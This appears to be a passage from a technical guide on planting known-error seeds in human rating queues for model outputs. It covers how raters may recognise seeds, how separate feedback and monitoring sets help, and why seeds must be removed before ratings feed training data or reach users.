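A seed that raters recognise can't measure how well they find natural errors. Suppose raters recognise half of the seeds and flag all of those, but catch only 40% of the other seeds and 40% of the natural errors. They will catch 70% of the seeds, and the developer will think they miss 30% of errors when they miss 60%. Raters who recognise seeds also defeat the sentinel scheme, because they can earn the bonuses without checking anything else.

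Raters can recognise seeds that repeat. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that workers can identify and flag known questions from a small pool once they recur. Raters may also recognise seeds that a developer has written in a different style or taken from an older model.

Immediate feedback makes seeds easier to recognize because raters find out which outputs were seeds. Over several weeks, a rater could learn what the developer's seeds look like. A developer could reduce this risk by replacing seeds often and giving the same kind of feedback on some natural outputs that experts have checked.

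Epping and colleagues recommend using separate sets of known items for feedback and for monitoring. The feedback set can contain extra errors, while the monitoring set should have the same prevalence as the real work. This way, the measurement excludes items that raters have already learned from. But at 2% prevalence, a monitoring set needs 5,000 outputs to include 100 errors. Raters will also still judge the monitoring set with the habits they learned from the feedback.

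### Keeping seeds out of the training data

Seeds that enter the training data by mistake could do more harm than the natural errors they help to catch. In the earlier example, the developer adds 89 seeds per 1,000 natural outputs and the rater misses 54% of errors, so the rater approves about 48 seeds and 11 natural errors. If the developer trained on everything the rater approved, the training data would contain 59 wrong outputs, compared with 17 if the developer had never added seeds.

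Developers therefore need to label seeds in a way that raters can't see, and remove them before anyone uses the ratings. Yin and colleagues leave sentinels out of their estimates and give the remaining ratings more weight to make up for the lost items. Leaving in even the seeds that raters catch would make the model look wrong far more often than it is. If the queue supplies answers to real users, the developer also has to remove any seed that a rater approves before it can reach a user who relies on it.
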